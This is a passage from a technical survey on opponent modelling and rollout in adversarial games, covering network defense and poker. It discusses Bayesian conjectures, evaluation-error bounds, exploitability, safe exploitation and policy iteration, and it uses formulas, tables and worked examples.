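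A player can also revise its conjecture without calculating probabilities. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) uses a 14-billion-parameter language model to plan the recovery from an attack. The model reads the system logs, picks a likely attack tactic from a set of plausible ones, and simulates several responses through to full recovery. It also predicts the type and priority of the next alerts. If the real alerts differ from the prediction, another model, GPT-5.2, reconsiders the tactic and picks one from a fixed list. The method requires no hand-built simulator, but it has no explicit measure of how strongly a surprising alert counts against the old tactic, and Li and colleagues' convergence theorem does not cover it.

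### Acting on one sampled conjecture

After drawing a horizon, the defender acts as if it were certain to be correct. Hammar and colleagues call this enforced certainty equivalence. The rollout still averages over the possible states and any randomness in the attacker's moves, but the defender ignores the other candidate horizons until the next draw.

The defender could instead calculate the action values against every candidate and average them, weighted by the posterior. Or it could first average the candidates' attack rates and run a single rollout against the resulting opponent. These methods can lead to different actions. Suppose the defender can see that the server is healthy, it gives the faster attacker a probability of 0.27, and its base strategy is never to restore.

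| Conjecture used in the rollout | Value of waiting | Value of restoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled attacker, rate 0.01 (drawn 73% of the time) | 2.48 | 3.23 | wait |
| Sampled attacker, rate 0.4 (drawn 27% of the time) | 23.48 | 22.13 | restore |
| Average cost over both attackers | 8.12 | 8.31 | wait |
| One averaged attacker, rate 0.115 | 15.24 | 14.72 | restore |

The averaged attacker is misleading because it matches neither candidate. If the defender never restores, the server has a 30% chance of surviving ten steps against the averaged attacker, whose rate is 0.115. Given the defender's uncertainty, the true chance is 66%, because the attacker is probably the slow one and will remain slow. Averaging the rates is exact for the next step, but the error grows over longer simulations.

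Averaging the costs is correct for a base strategy that does not react to new evidence. An ideal player would also update the posterior within each simulation, since a quiet period is evidence of a slow attacker. Southey and colleagues do this for a single hand of poker by working through the tree of possible cards and bets. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so they approximate it with 1,000 opponent strategies drawn from the prior.

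They compare this response to the whole posterior with two simpler ones: playing against the most probable strategy, and playing against a strategy drawn from the posterior, known as Thompson's response. In matches of 200 hands of Leduc hold'em, all three performed similarly against opponents with fixed strategies. When the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, one of the 1,000 candidates dominated the posterior in fewer than 20 hands, so the three methods were soon responding to nearly the same conjecture.

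The response to the whole posterior did substantially worse than the other two responses when the opponent was also learning. Southey and colleagues suspect that the posterior stayed spread over several strategies that called for conflicting responses. They draw no firm conclusion, because a learning opponent violates their assumption of a fixed strategy.

Sampling takes little computation because the player computes the opponent's rollout for only one candidate when it chooses an action. It also makes the player try different responses, but the player sometimes acts on an unlikely conjecture. In conjectural online learning, the player draws a new conjecture at every step, so it may start a plan that makes sense against one attacker and drop it when it draws another. Southey and colleagues avoid such changes within a hand by choosing a response at the start and keeping it until the end.

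### Which candidates the posterior favours

As observations accumulate, the posterior favours the candidates whose predictions are closest to what the player actually observes. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$K(\hat\ell,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\ln \frac{P(o \mid \ell, b)}{P(o \mid \hat\ell, b)}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the opponent's true horizon. The outer average is over the beliefs that both players have held during the game, with weights $\nu$ for how often each pair of beliefs occurred. The inner average is over the observations that the real opponent produces. The divergence is zero if the candidate predicts the correct probabilities throughout and positive otherwise.

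Li and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \sum_{\hat\ell} \left[K(\hat\ell,\nu_t) - K^*(\nu_t)\right]\mu_{t+1}(\hat\ell) = 0,$$

where $\nu_t$ contains the weights up to step $t$ and $K^*$ is the smallest divergence of any candidate. No term can be negative, so the total probability of candidates clearly worse than the best must shrink to zero. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates, each with a positive starting probability. At least one candidate must also give a positive probability to every observation that can occur, since otherwise Bayes' rule could require division by zero.

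With two candidates, the proof follows from repeated use of Bayes' rule. After $t$ observations, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is approximately

$$\frac{\mu_{t+1}(\hat\ell_2)}{\mu_{t+1}(\hat\ell_1)} \approx \frac{\mu_1(\hat\ell_2)}{\mu_1(\hat\ell_1)}\, \exp\left(-t\left[K(\hat\ell_2,\nu_t) - K(\hat\ell_1,\nu_t)\right]\right).$$

The candidate with the larger divergence therefore loses probability exponentially fast. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) apply the same argument to players whose models of the world may all be wrong.

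Suppose the real attack rate in the server game is 0.2 and the candidates are still 0.01 and 0.4. The divergence per unprotected step is 0.43 for the first and 0.09 for the second. After 20 such steps, the odds in favour of 0.4 are typically about 850 to 1. They favour 0.4 even though 0.01 is slightly closer to 0.2, because a rate of 0.01 makes each break-in very unlikely.

The defender is then almost certain of a rate twice the true one. A posterior compares the candidates only with each other, so a high probability does not mean a candidate fits well. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a separate statistical test, which checks during play whether the hypothesised behaviour is consistent with the opponent's actions.

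Even when the theorem holds, the posterior may not converge. Probability can keep shifting between two candidates that predict equally well, and the best candidate may change as the players reach different beliefs. Hammar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for conjectures about the game itself. It covers continuous ranges of candidates, but it requires extra smoothness conditions and a true game that stays the same.

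The theorem also differs from the algorithm. The formula for $K$ treats each horizon as one fixed strategy, but in the algorithm, the strategy for a given horizon depends on the defender's last strategy and changes whenever the defender's strategy does. The result is therefore easiest to interpret once both sides' strategies have nearly stopped changing.

### Why the true strategy can lose

The player predicts the opponent's moves from its own belief about the state, so even the opponent's true strategy can give poor predictions, and the player may choose another candidate instead.

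Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker attempts a break-in with probability 0.4 if it thinks the server is probably healthy and 0.01 otherwise. The attacker knows that the server is healthy, but the defender has seen several false alerts and thinks it is probably compromised. The defender can detect attempts but cannot tell whether they succeed. It considers two candidates for the attacker's strategy. One is the true strategy, and the other attempts a break-in with probability 0.2 regardless of what the attacker thinks about the server.

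The defender calculates from its own belief that the true strategy would attack with probability 0.01. By this calculation, an observed attempt is 20 times as likely under the wrong candidate as under the true one. If the two beliefs stay this far apart, the divergence is 1.18 for the true strategy and 0.10 for the wrong one, so more data would make the defender more confident in the wrong strategy.

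In the version by Hammar and colleagues, the attacker knows the defender's belief, so the true horizon has a divergence of zero. If the attacker does not know this belief, a wrong candidate horizon may give better predictions of the next observation because it compensates for the defender's mistaken belief. That advantage may disappear if the belief changes.

### Actions the player never tries

A conjecture can predict everything the player observes and still be wrong about actions the player has not tried. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which shows that if players never give probability zero to an event that can happen, their predictions become arbitrarily accurate, but only for the play that actually occurs. Esponda and Pouzo make this limit explicit. Their divergence weights each action by how often the player takes it, so it does not restrict beliefs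 about actions the player never takes. Rollout needs a prediction for every available action, including ones the player never takes.

In the server game, a player can get stuck. Restoring leaves the server healthy whether or not the attacker tried to break in, so a defender who can see only the server's state learns nothing about the attack rate. The defender in the table who uses the averaged attacker restores the healthy server, so the posterior stays at 0.27. If each rollout starts from the same base strategy, the defender makes the same choice forever. Both candidates predict a healthy server at every step, so their divergences are equal and the theorem cannot separate them. If the real rate is 0.01, the defender's total cost is 10, while the best response would have a cost of 0.09. A defender who samples would wait in 73% of steps at first and learn from each of them.

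Southey and colleagues saw the same problem in an earlier poker program that relied on observed frequencies. Those frequencies could lead it to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand, and it would then fold with high probability. Folding ends the hand before the opponent shows its cards, so the program never got the observations that would have corrected the mistake.

A wrong belief can persist even when the correct model is among the possibilities considered. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a decision-maker who chooses $x$ and observes $y = \alpha + \beta x$ plus random noise. The decision-maker knows this formula and learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by Bayes' rule. For example, $x$ could be an advertising budget that costs $x^2/2$ and $y$ the resulting sales. If the true values are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta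 = 2$, the best budget is 2. An advertiser who believes that $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ spends 1 and predicts average sales of 3. True average sales at that budget are also 3, so the data collected there do not contradict the belief.

Small changes in the budget may not be enough to reveal the error, because the information about $\beta$ grows with the square of the distance between the new budget and the average of past ones. Small revisions of the belief lead to small changes in the budget, which yield even less information. Kaji and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, for almost all true values, the estimate of $\beta$ converges to a wrong number with probability 1. The main conditions are that the action depends smoothly on the posterior and responds to changes in $\beta$ that the current data cannot detect. The result does not directly apply to a defender who has only two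 actions and draws its conjecture at random, but that defender faces the same underlying difficulty.

A set of candidate horizons gives predictions for untried actions, because each horizon determines a complete strategy for the opponent. These predictions rest on the assumption that the opponent uses rollout, and the player cannot check them without trying the actions. Albrecht and colleagues mention earlier methods that explore deliberately by estimating the value of a new observation. Ordinary rollout leaves this value out when it evaluates an action, because its simulations keep the conjecture fixed and return to a base strategy that would not use what the player had learned.

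## When the real opponent differs from the conjecture

The policy improvement theorem compares the costs of two strategies against the conjectured opponent and guarantees nothing about their costs against the real one. A player with a wrong conjecture can therefore do every calculation correctly and still end up worse off.

In the server game, rollout against a conjectured attack rate of 0.2 switched the defender from never restoring to always restoring. Starting from a healthy server (H), this change lowered the conjectured cost from 19.29 to 10. If the attacker never attacks, the same change raises the actual cost from 0 to 10.

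### The two evaluation errors

Let $e(\pi) = J^{\pi,\sigma} - J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$ be the error in evaluating a strategy $\pi$, meaning its actual cost minus its conjectured cost. Adding and subtracting the conjectured costs gives

$$\underbrace{J^{\tilde\pi,\sigma} - J^{\pi,\sigma}}_{\text{actual change}} = \underbrace{J^{\tilde\pi,\hat\sigma} - J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}}_{\text{conjectured change}} + e(\tilde\pi) - e(\pi).$$

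The theorem ensures only that the conjectured change is not positive. In the example it is $10 - 19.29 = -9.29$. The error for the new strategy is zero, because always restoring costs 10 against any attacker. The defender's only error is in the cost of the old strategy, doing nothing, and it equals $0 - 19.29 = -19.29$. The sum is $-9.29 + 0 + 19.29 = 10$, which matches the actual rise.

Errors that affect both strategies equally cancel, so a poor conjecture can still lead to an improvement. Starting from H, always restoring does better than never restoring whenever the real attack rate exceeds 1/18, or about 0.056. The defender who conjectures 0.2 therefore gains whether the real rate is 0.06 or 0.9.

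### How accurate the conjecture must be

A bound on the two errors gives a sufficient condition for actual improvement. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With only two actions, it is the absolute difference in the probability of either one. Suppose that the total variation distance between the real and conjectured action probabilities is at most $\delta$ in every state, and that every stage cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$.

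Consider the first step of some strategy $\pi$. For each opponent action, the current cost plus the conjectured future cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Changing the opponent's action probabilities by $\delta$ can shift the average of such a quantity by at most $\delta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining error is the evaluation error at the next state, discounted once. The largest error over all states therefore satisfies

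$$\|e(\pi)\| \le \frac{\delta c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\,\|e(\pi)\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|e(\pi)\| \le \frac{\delta c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The two errors may point in opposite directions. Improvement from a given state is thus certain if the conjectured gain there exceeds

$$\frac{2\delta c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the server game, $c_{\max} = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so each estimate is off by at most $300\delta$. With a conjectured gain of 9.29, this bound guarantees an improvement only if the real attack rate is within 0.0155 of the conjectured 0.2. In fact, the rate only has to be above 0.056. If the attacker never attacks, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound on each error is 60, although no strategy in this game can cost more than 30.

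Still, the bound cannot be much smaller in general. A defender who never restores and conjectures no attacks expects a cost of 0 from H. If the real attack rate is 0.001, the cost is 0.268 and the bound is 0.3. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) obtains the same dependence on the discount factor for a different quantity. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and a player plans with transition probabilities whose absolute errors sum to at most $\tau$. The paper's method then finds a strategy whose actual cost is within the order of $\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimum. It also limits how far the action probabilities stray from the optimal ones, so the player can correct the strategy later by learning from real play.

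Much of the slack comes from treating all states and actions alike. An exact formula weights each mistake by how often it matters, as the identity of Hansson and Wahlberg does for errors in a value estimate:

$$e(\pi)(s_0) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_w \left[\sigma(w \mid s) - \hat\sigma(w \mid s)\right] U(s,w).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ against the real opponent, and $U(s,w)$ is the total cost of following $\pi$ from $s$ if the opponent plays $w$ now and follows the conjecture afterwards. For the defender who never restores, an attack on a healthy server raises this cost by 9.64, from 17.36 to 27. Overestimating the attack rate by 0.2 therefore adds 1.93 to the estimate per visit to H. Against an attacker who never attacks, the defender makes 10 discounted visits to H, which gives the full error of 19.29. For a defender who always restores, an attack does not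 change the cost, so a wrong attack rate causes no error.

A hidden state adds another error, because the player also uses the conjecture to interpret its observations. Let $\beta$ be the total variation distance between the player's belief and the belief it would have reached with the opponent's true strategy. The player then starts its simulations from the wrong mixture of states, which can shift each estimate by up to a further $\beta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the earlier example with one alert, conjectured attack rates of 0.2 and 0.05 gave probabilities of 0.67 and 0.30 that the server was compromised. If the player conjectures 0.2 and the true rate is 0.05, the error of 0.15 in the rate leads to a $\beta$ of 0.37, and the extra error in each estimate can be as large as 11.

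### Underestimating an opponent

The attacker who never attacks is weaker than the defender conjectured. Underestimating the opponent is more dangerous, because the new strategy can then perform worse than the player calculated.

Suppose the defender always restores, cannot see the server's state, knows the server starts healthy, and conjectures that nobody will attack. Since the conjecture rules out attacks, Bayes' rule keeps the probability of a compromise at zero however many alerts arrive, and the defender dismisses them all as false. Waiting always looks like a smaller loss than restoring, by 9 to 10, so rollout makes the defender stop restoring. The table compares the first example with this one, where the real attack rate is 0.2.

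| From a healthy server | Attacker overestimated | Attacker underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectured rate / real rate | 0.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Base strategy → rollout strategy | never → always restore | always → never restore |
| Conjectured cost | 19.29 → 10 | 10 → 0 |
| Actual cost | 0 → 10 | 10 → 19.29 |
| Error for the old strategy | −19.29 | 0 |
| Error for the new strategy | 0 | 19.29 |

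The overcautious defender at least incurs a cost of no more than the 10 it calculated. In general, the conjectured cost is an upper limit on the actual cost if the conjectured opponent does at least as much damage to the new strategy as the real one does. Otherwise, the actual cost can be higher. Choosing the action with the lowest conjectured cost makes this worse, because it favors the actions whose cost the conjecture understates most.

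Gundawar and colleagues describe this problem in chess. Their program uses a chess engine, called the nominal opponent, to predict the opponent's reply, then evaluates the resulting position. If the engine predicts a weak reply when the opponent has a strong one, the program may choose a losing move because the position after the weak reply looks good. Their experiments indicate that the nominal opponent should play at least as well as the real one. But an opponent's strength depends on the strategy it faces, so the worst-case opponent for one strategy may be harmless to another.

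### Exploitability

A player who responds to a conjecture also becomes predictable. In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is the most that an opponent can make it cost beyond the equilibrium cost $v$:

$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi) = \max_\sigma J^{\pi,\sigma} - v.$$

In the earlier two-door game, the guard's equilibrium strategy is to choose a door at random, which costs 5. Always protecting the left door costs 4 against the conjectured opponent but can cost 10 against a different one. The guard therefore accepts an exploitability of 5 to gain 1 if the conjecture is right.

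Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the effect in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They estimated the strategies of seven poker programs by counting each program's actions, typically over 5 million hands. They computed a best response to each estimated strategy in a simplified version of the game, then played each response against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium player. The results are in thousandths of a small bet won per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

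| Player | Against the program it was built for | Against the equilibrium player | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −210 | −129 |
| Response to A60 | 2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to S1399 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
| Response to S2298 | 33 | −41 | 2 |
| Equilibrium player | – | 0 | 56 |

A60 is a very weak program that the equilibrium player beats by 93, yet all six responses built for other programs lost to it, by between 48 and 557. Small differences between opponents also mattered. S1239 and S1399 come from the same equilibrium calculation, stopped after different numbers of iterations. The response built for S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response built for S1239.

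*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that a slightly wrong model makes even a full best response only slightly worse. The bound above is consistent with this, but its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ can mean that the model must be very accurate to keep the loss small. The same paper warns that an opponent may cause the error deliberately, by playing one way until the player adapts and then exploiting the adaptation. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in such games as "quite limited" so far.

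### Preparing for the worst case

The most cautious remedy does without a conjecture. In minimax rollout, which Bertsekas and Li (2025) present in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, the player assumes that the opponent will do the greatest possible damage to the base strategy. The value of an action becomes

$$\tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \max_{w_0, w_1, \ldots} \left[c(s,a,w_0) + \gamma c(s_1,\pi(s_1),w_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,\pi(s_2),w_2) + \cdots\right]$$

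for a game with no other randomness, and the player takes the action with the lowest value. Random simulation no longer works, because an average over sampled opponent moves is not a maximum. The player has to search for the most damaging sequence, which is a longest-path problem.

Bertsekas and Li state that this rollout improves on the base strategy's worst-case cost if the base strategy is sequentially consistent, meaning that it continues from a later state as it would have in the earlier calculation. In the server game, the worst case for never restoring is an immediate attack, which costs 27 from H. Restoring once before following that strategy lowers this to $1 + 0.9 \times 27 = 25.3$, so the defender always restores and its worst-case cost falls to 10. Against the attacker who never attacks, the defender's actual cost still rises from 0 to 10.

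A player can be less pessimistic by considering only plausible conjectures. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set of conjectures that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability. With the same probability, the player's expected payoff is then above its minimax payoff, the amount it could secure against any opponent. The player can exploit the opponent more as observations accumulate.

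Minimising the worst case over the set does not ensure an actual improvement either. If the defender considers every attack rate from 0 to 0.2, the worst case is 0.2, and rollout gives the same harmful result as before. A stricter rule avoids this by letting the player depart from the base strategy only if the new action's value is no higher than the base strategy's cost under every conjecture in the set. The policy improvement theorem then applies to each conjecture separately, so the actual cost cannot rise if the opponent's real strategy is in the set.

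Under this rule, the defender restores a compromised server because this lowers the cost at every attack rate. The defender leaves a healthy server alone because restoring it would raise the cost at rates below 0.056. The resulting strategy is the best response to every attack rate in the set.

How much this rule permits depends on the evidence. Two attacks in ten unprotected steps give a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about 0.03 to 0.56, so the defender still waits in H. Twenty attacks in a hundred steps narrow the interval to about 0.13 to 0.29, and the defender then restores healthy servers too. This improves on never restoring, but its cost is 10, while the more hesitant defender's cost is only 1.53 at a rate of 0.2. The rule protects against a wrong conjecture but not against the overreaction of a single step from a poor base strategy. It can also block all change. For example,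 a guard who thinks that the intruder may favour either door will keep choosing at random.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues look for a compromise between a best response and an equilibrium strategy. They suppose that the opponent follows the model $\hat\sigma$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible, knowing the player's strategy. In terms of costs, their restricted Nash response minimises

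$$p\,J^{\pi,\hat\sigma} + (1-p)\max_\sigma J^{\pi,\sigma}.$$

With $p = 0$ this is an equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. For any $p$ above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model, because such a strategy would lower the first term without raising the second, giving a sum below the minimum.

The player computes responses for several values of $p$ and chooses among them, rather than fixing a limit on exploitability in advance. In poker, Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the gain against the model greatly reduced exploitability. The guard cannot make such a trade, because each unit of gain adds five units of exploitability. The guard's restricted response is to choose at random when $p$ is below 5/6 and always to protect the left door when $p$ is above 5/6.

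A simpler compromise is to compute an equilibrium strategy and a best response separately and mix them. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) notes that this takes only about twice the computation of the best response, and that the weight on each strategy controls both gain and exploitability. In poker, this gives a much worse trade-off between the two than the restricted response does, because the mixture keeps some of the best response's weaknesses. The restricted response avoids many of them because it allows for an opponent who would attack them. But the player must solve a modified version of the whole game to compute it, and solve it again whenever the opponent model changes.

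### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted responses can still lose to an opponent who differs from the model. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) study in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* how a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit an opponent's mistakes and still do at least as well in expectation as with an equilibrium strategy. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) summarise the principle in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, the player tracks its profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount.

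Suppose the intruder in the guard game can also stay away, which costs the guard nothing. A guard who chooses at random has an expected cost of 0.5 at each step in which the intruder comes, so an intruder who stays away once gives the guard a profit of 0.5. The guard may then protect the left door with certainty for one step. If the intruder goes right, the cost is 1, which is 0.5 more than the equilibrium cost and uses up the profit. (This ignores discounting.)

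In the original game, where the intruder has to pick a door, the guard never earns any profit to risk. Its equilibrium strategy is to protect a door at random, which costs 0.5 per step on average whichever door the intruder picks, so even an intruder who always goes left makes no mistake that the guard can profit from. The safety condition therefore keeps the guard at this strategy forever, although it could reduce its cost to zero against that intruder by always protecting the left door.

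The player also has to know an equilibrium strategy, which restricts the method to small games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, relax this requirement by replacing the equilibrium value with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to the opponent does not make the player more exploitable than it already was. Both guarantees are weaker, but players in large games can use them.

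### Checking the finished strategy

Li and Huang propose calculating the worst case before each change of strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a deviation only if its confidence interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the program checks them, and the chance of any false detection in a whole match is at most 5%. The opponent model then includes only the smallest deviation that each interval allows.

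The program computes restricted responses to this model for several values of $p$. For each candidate, it searches the full game tree for the most damaging opponent and rejects the candidate if the loss exceeds a fixed limit. This check does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the gain but cannot raise the expected loss above the limit. This holds even if the opponent knows the player's strategy.

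Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a version of poker with a six-card deck. Against one opponent with many small deviations from equilibrium, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Across 24 opponents, their method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that exploits only after profit is proven. Simple mixing with the same model reached an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget. In 36,000 hands against adversarial opponents in three games, the method never exceeded its certified loss by more than the numerical tolerance.

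The budget applies to each hand, so a player can lose up to that amount on every hand of the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's condition is stricter because it limits the total loss. The check also requires searching the complete game tree, which is impossible in full-size poker or a large network. In a larger version of Leduc, the program often lacked enough evidence in short matches to confirm any deviation, and so gained nothing from it.

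### Several continuations at the end of the search

Beyond the lookahead, ordinary rollout assumes that the player follows the base strategy and the opponent follows the conjecture. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) allows the opponent several continuations. Its critic estimates the value of each position for several variations on the opponent's trained strategy. At the end of the lookahead, the opponent chooses the variation that suits it best, while the player continues with its own trained strategy. An action then looks good only if it does well against every variation.

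They also address errors in the player's belief. In their Battleships example, a player who wrongly thinks that one of two possible ship positions is slightly more likely always shoots there first, and an opponent can exploit this by never using that position. To prevent this, the search does not assume that the opponent's earlier moves followed the conjecture. At the start of the search, the opponent may either accept the value it would have had against the player's old strategy or play on against the new one. The new strategy therefore has to perform well whatever hidden position the opponent is in.

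This construction yields part of an equilibrium strategy if it uses exact values for optimal play after the search. The player is protected only against continuations that resemble those in the set when the construction instead uses a trained critic and a limited set of variations. In tests, Kubíček and colleagues found that search made the trained strategy less exploitable in a small version of the card game Goofspiel and left it about as exploitable as before in Leduc hold'em.

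Such caution can also waste information about a weak opponent. Milec and colleagues note that earlier robust methods assume rational play beyond the search depth, so they cannot exploit later mistakes. Their method searches two copies of the game, as a restricted Nash response does. In one copy, the opponent follows the model even beyond the search depth. In the other, it chooses freely from a set of continuations. Against opponents who make mistakes beyond the search depth, the method more than doubled the player's payoff in poker and Battleships. However, it is given the model of the opponent rather than learning it during play.

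### Keeping the base action

Fortification is a much simpler safeguard. The player compares the action rollout recommends with the base strategy's action, and keeps the base action if its estimate is better than that of the rollout action. In the chess program of Gundawar and colleagues, the base action is the move the evaluating engine would play, and the program uses that engine's evaluation to choose between the two moves.

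Comparing two estimates helps only if the second does not share the first one's error. A defender who compares waiting and restoring under the same conjectured attack rate of 0.2 gets the same answer both times. In chess, the engine's evaluation comes from a search over many possible replies, whereas the rollout considers only the one reply that the nominal opponent would make. The comparison can therefore catch a move that works only if the opponent replies badly, but it gives no formal guarantee against the real opponent.

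Read literally, the rule would almost always choose the engine's move, because the program defines that move as the one with the engine's best evaluation. The rule can choose the rollout move only if the two evaluations tie or the engine's minimum is inexact. Gundawar and colleagues mention one reason it may be inexact, which is that some engines discard legal moves during their search. They report that fortification helps against very strong opponents, who punish small errors, and may slightly reduce the advantage against weak ones.

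## Repeated improvement when the opponent also learns

An opponent who learns changes its strategy in response to the player's, so a new strategy that does better than the old one at first may do worse once the opponent adapts. Whether repeated improvement produces lasting gains depends on how each side forms its conjecture and which strategy it improves.

### Improving in circles

The guard game is a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. The guard wants to pick the same door as the intruder, and the intruder wants to pick the other one. Suppose each expects the other to repeat its last choice and responds to that.

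| Step | Guard | Intruder | Guard's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | 0 |
| 2 | left | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | right | 0 |
| 4 | right | left | 1 |
| 5 | left | left | 0 |

Every change of door improves a player's result against the opponent's last choice, but after four steps both players are back where they started. The guard's average cost is 0.5, the same as if it chose at random. The guard is also predictable, so an intruder who worked out its rule could evade it every time by switching doors at every step. Li and colleagues saw costs oscillate in their simulated network game when the two sides learned approximate best responses to each other.

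In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past actions instead of the last one. The guard protects the door that the intruder has used more often, and the intruder picks the door that the guard has protected less often. If both start on the left and stay put when the counts are tied, they go through the same four combinations, but stay in successive ones for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 steps and so on. After 993 steps, the guard has protected the right-hand door 53% of the time, at an average cost of 0.516 per step. Julia Robinson proved the same year that both players' averages converge to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game under fictitious play. Shapley showed in 1964 that the averages can cycle forever if the game is not zero-sum.

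Averaging slows the cycle because each new observation changes the conjecture less than the one before. For the same reason, a player who has watched an opponent for 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 more to recognise a complete change of strategy. Only the averages converge, and at any given step the guard still picks one predictable door.

Conjectural online learning has features of both methods. Its posterior weights all past observations equally, but each candidate attacker responds to the defender's latest strategy, so the conjecture can still change abruptly from one step to the next.

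### Which strategy to improve

Let $\hat\sigma_t$ be the conjecture at step $t$ and $\pi_t$ the rollout strategy computed from it. Hammar and colleagues restart every rollout from the same base strategy $\pi_1$, so the single-step theorem gives

$$J^{\pi_t,\hat\sigma_t} \le J^{\pi_1,\hat\sigma_t}.$$

Li and colleagues start from the previous strategy, which gives

$$J^{\pi_t,\hat\sigma_t} \le J^{\pi_{t-1},\hat\sigma_t}.$$

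If the conjecture never changes, improvements accumulate with a moving base, which is then ordinary policy iteration, but not with a fixed one. In the server game, suppose the defender's fixed base strategy is to never restore. Looking one step ahead, the defender restores at every step as long as its conjectured attack rate exceeds 0.056. A defender with a moving base switches at the second step to restoring only compromised servers, whatever its conjectured attack rate is by then.

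A changing conjecture can also make a moving base worse than the original strategy. Take the intruder who must scan a network before exploiting a weakness, for a total payoff of 3.1. Its base strategy is to scan and then exploit, and it looks one step ahead. It first conjectures that the defender blocks every exploit, so it gives up both actions. It then conjectures that exploits work again. With the fixed base, it would scan and expect 3.1. With a moving base, its base strategy is now to do nothing, so it expects no exploit to follow a scan and stays idle. It needs a second step with the favourable conjecture to recover, and if the conjecture alternates at every step, it never scans again.

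We can put a limit on this loss by adding up the moving-base inequalities:

$$J^{\pi_t,\hat\sigma_t} \le J^{\pi_1,\hat\sigma_1} + \sum_{i=2}^{t}\left[J^{\pi_{i-1},\hat\sigma_i} - J^{\pi_{i-1},\hat\sigma_{i-1}}\right].$$

Each bracket is the change in an old strategy's cost when the conjecture changes. If the action probabilities in the conjecture change by at most $\delta$, the bracket is at most $\delta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $300\delta$ in the server game. The strategy therefore keeps its accumulated improvements if the conjecture converges quickly, but a change of 0.01 in the attack rate may cancel an improvement of 3.

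The moving base also takes more computation when the player cannot store the strategy in a table. Simulating $\pi_{t-1}$ then requires a rollout at every simulated move, which in turn requires simulating $\pi_{t-2}$. A learned estimate of the cost avoids these nested rollouts but introduces approximation errors.

Neither inequality bounds the player's actual cost. Both apply to the cost of following $\pi_t$ forever against $\hat\sigma_t$, but the player takes one action and then computes a new strategy against a new conjecture. Suppose the guard's base strategy is to choose a door at random, at a cost of 5, and at each step it conjectures that the intruder will always use the door it used last. Rollout lowers the conjectured cost from 5 to 0 at each step, but the actual cost against an intruder who alternates between the doors is 10.

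### Policy iteration for both sides at once

A player who knows the rules of a zero-sum game can try to improve both sides' strategies on paper before playing. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the simplest method in 1969, now often called naive policy iteration. It applies to zero-sum stochastic games, also known as Markov games:

1. Calculate the total value of the game in every state if both sides keep their current strategies.
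2. In each state, write down a one-shot game whose entries are the payment at this step plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Solve these one-shot games, give both sides the equilibrium strategies, and repeat.

*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a classical example in which the method fails. With the signs reversed, the opponent pays the player at every step until the game ends, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.75$. The player chooses A or B and the opponent chooses X or Y. The payments are 3 for AX, 6 for AY, 2 for BX and 1 for BY. After AY, the game ends with probability 2/3. If $v$ is the value of continuing, the entries of the one-shot game are $3 + 0.75v$ for AX, $6 + 0.25v$ for AY, $2 + 0.75v$ for BX and $1 + 0.75v$ for BY.

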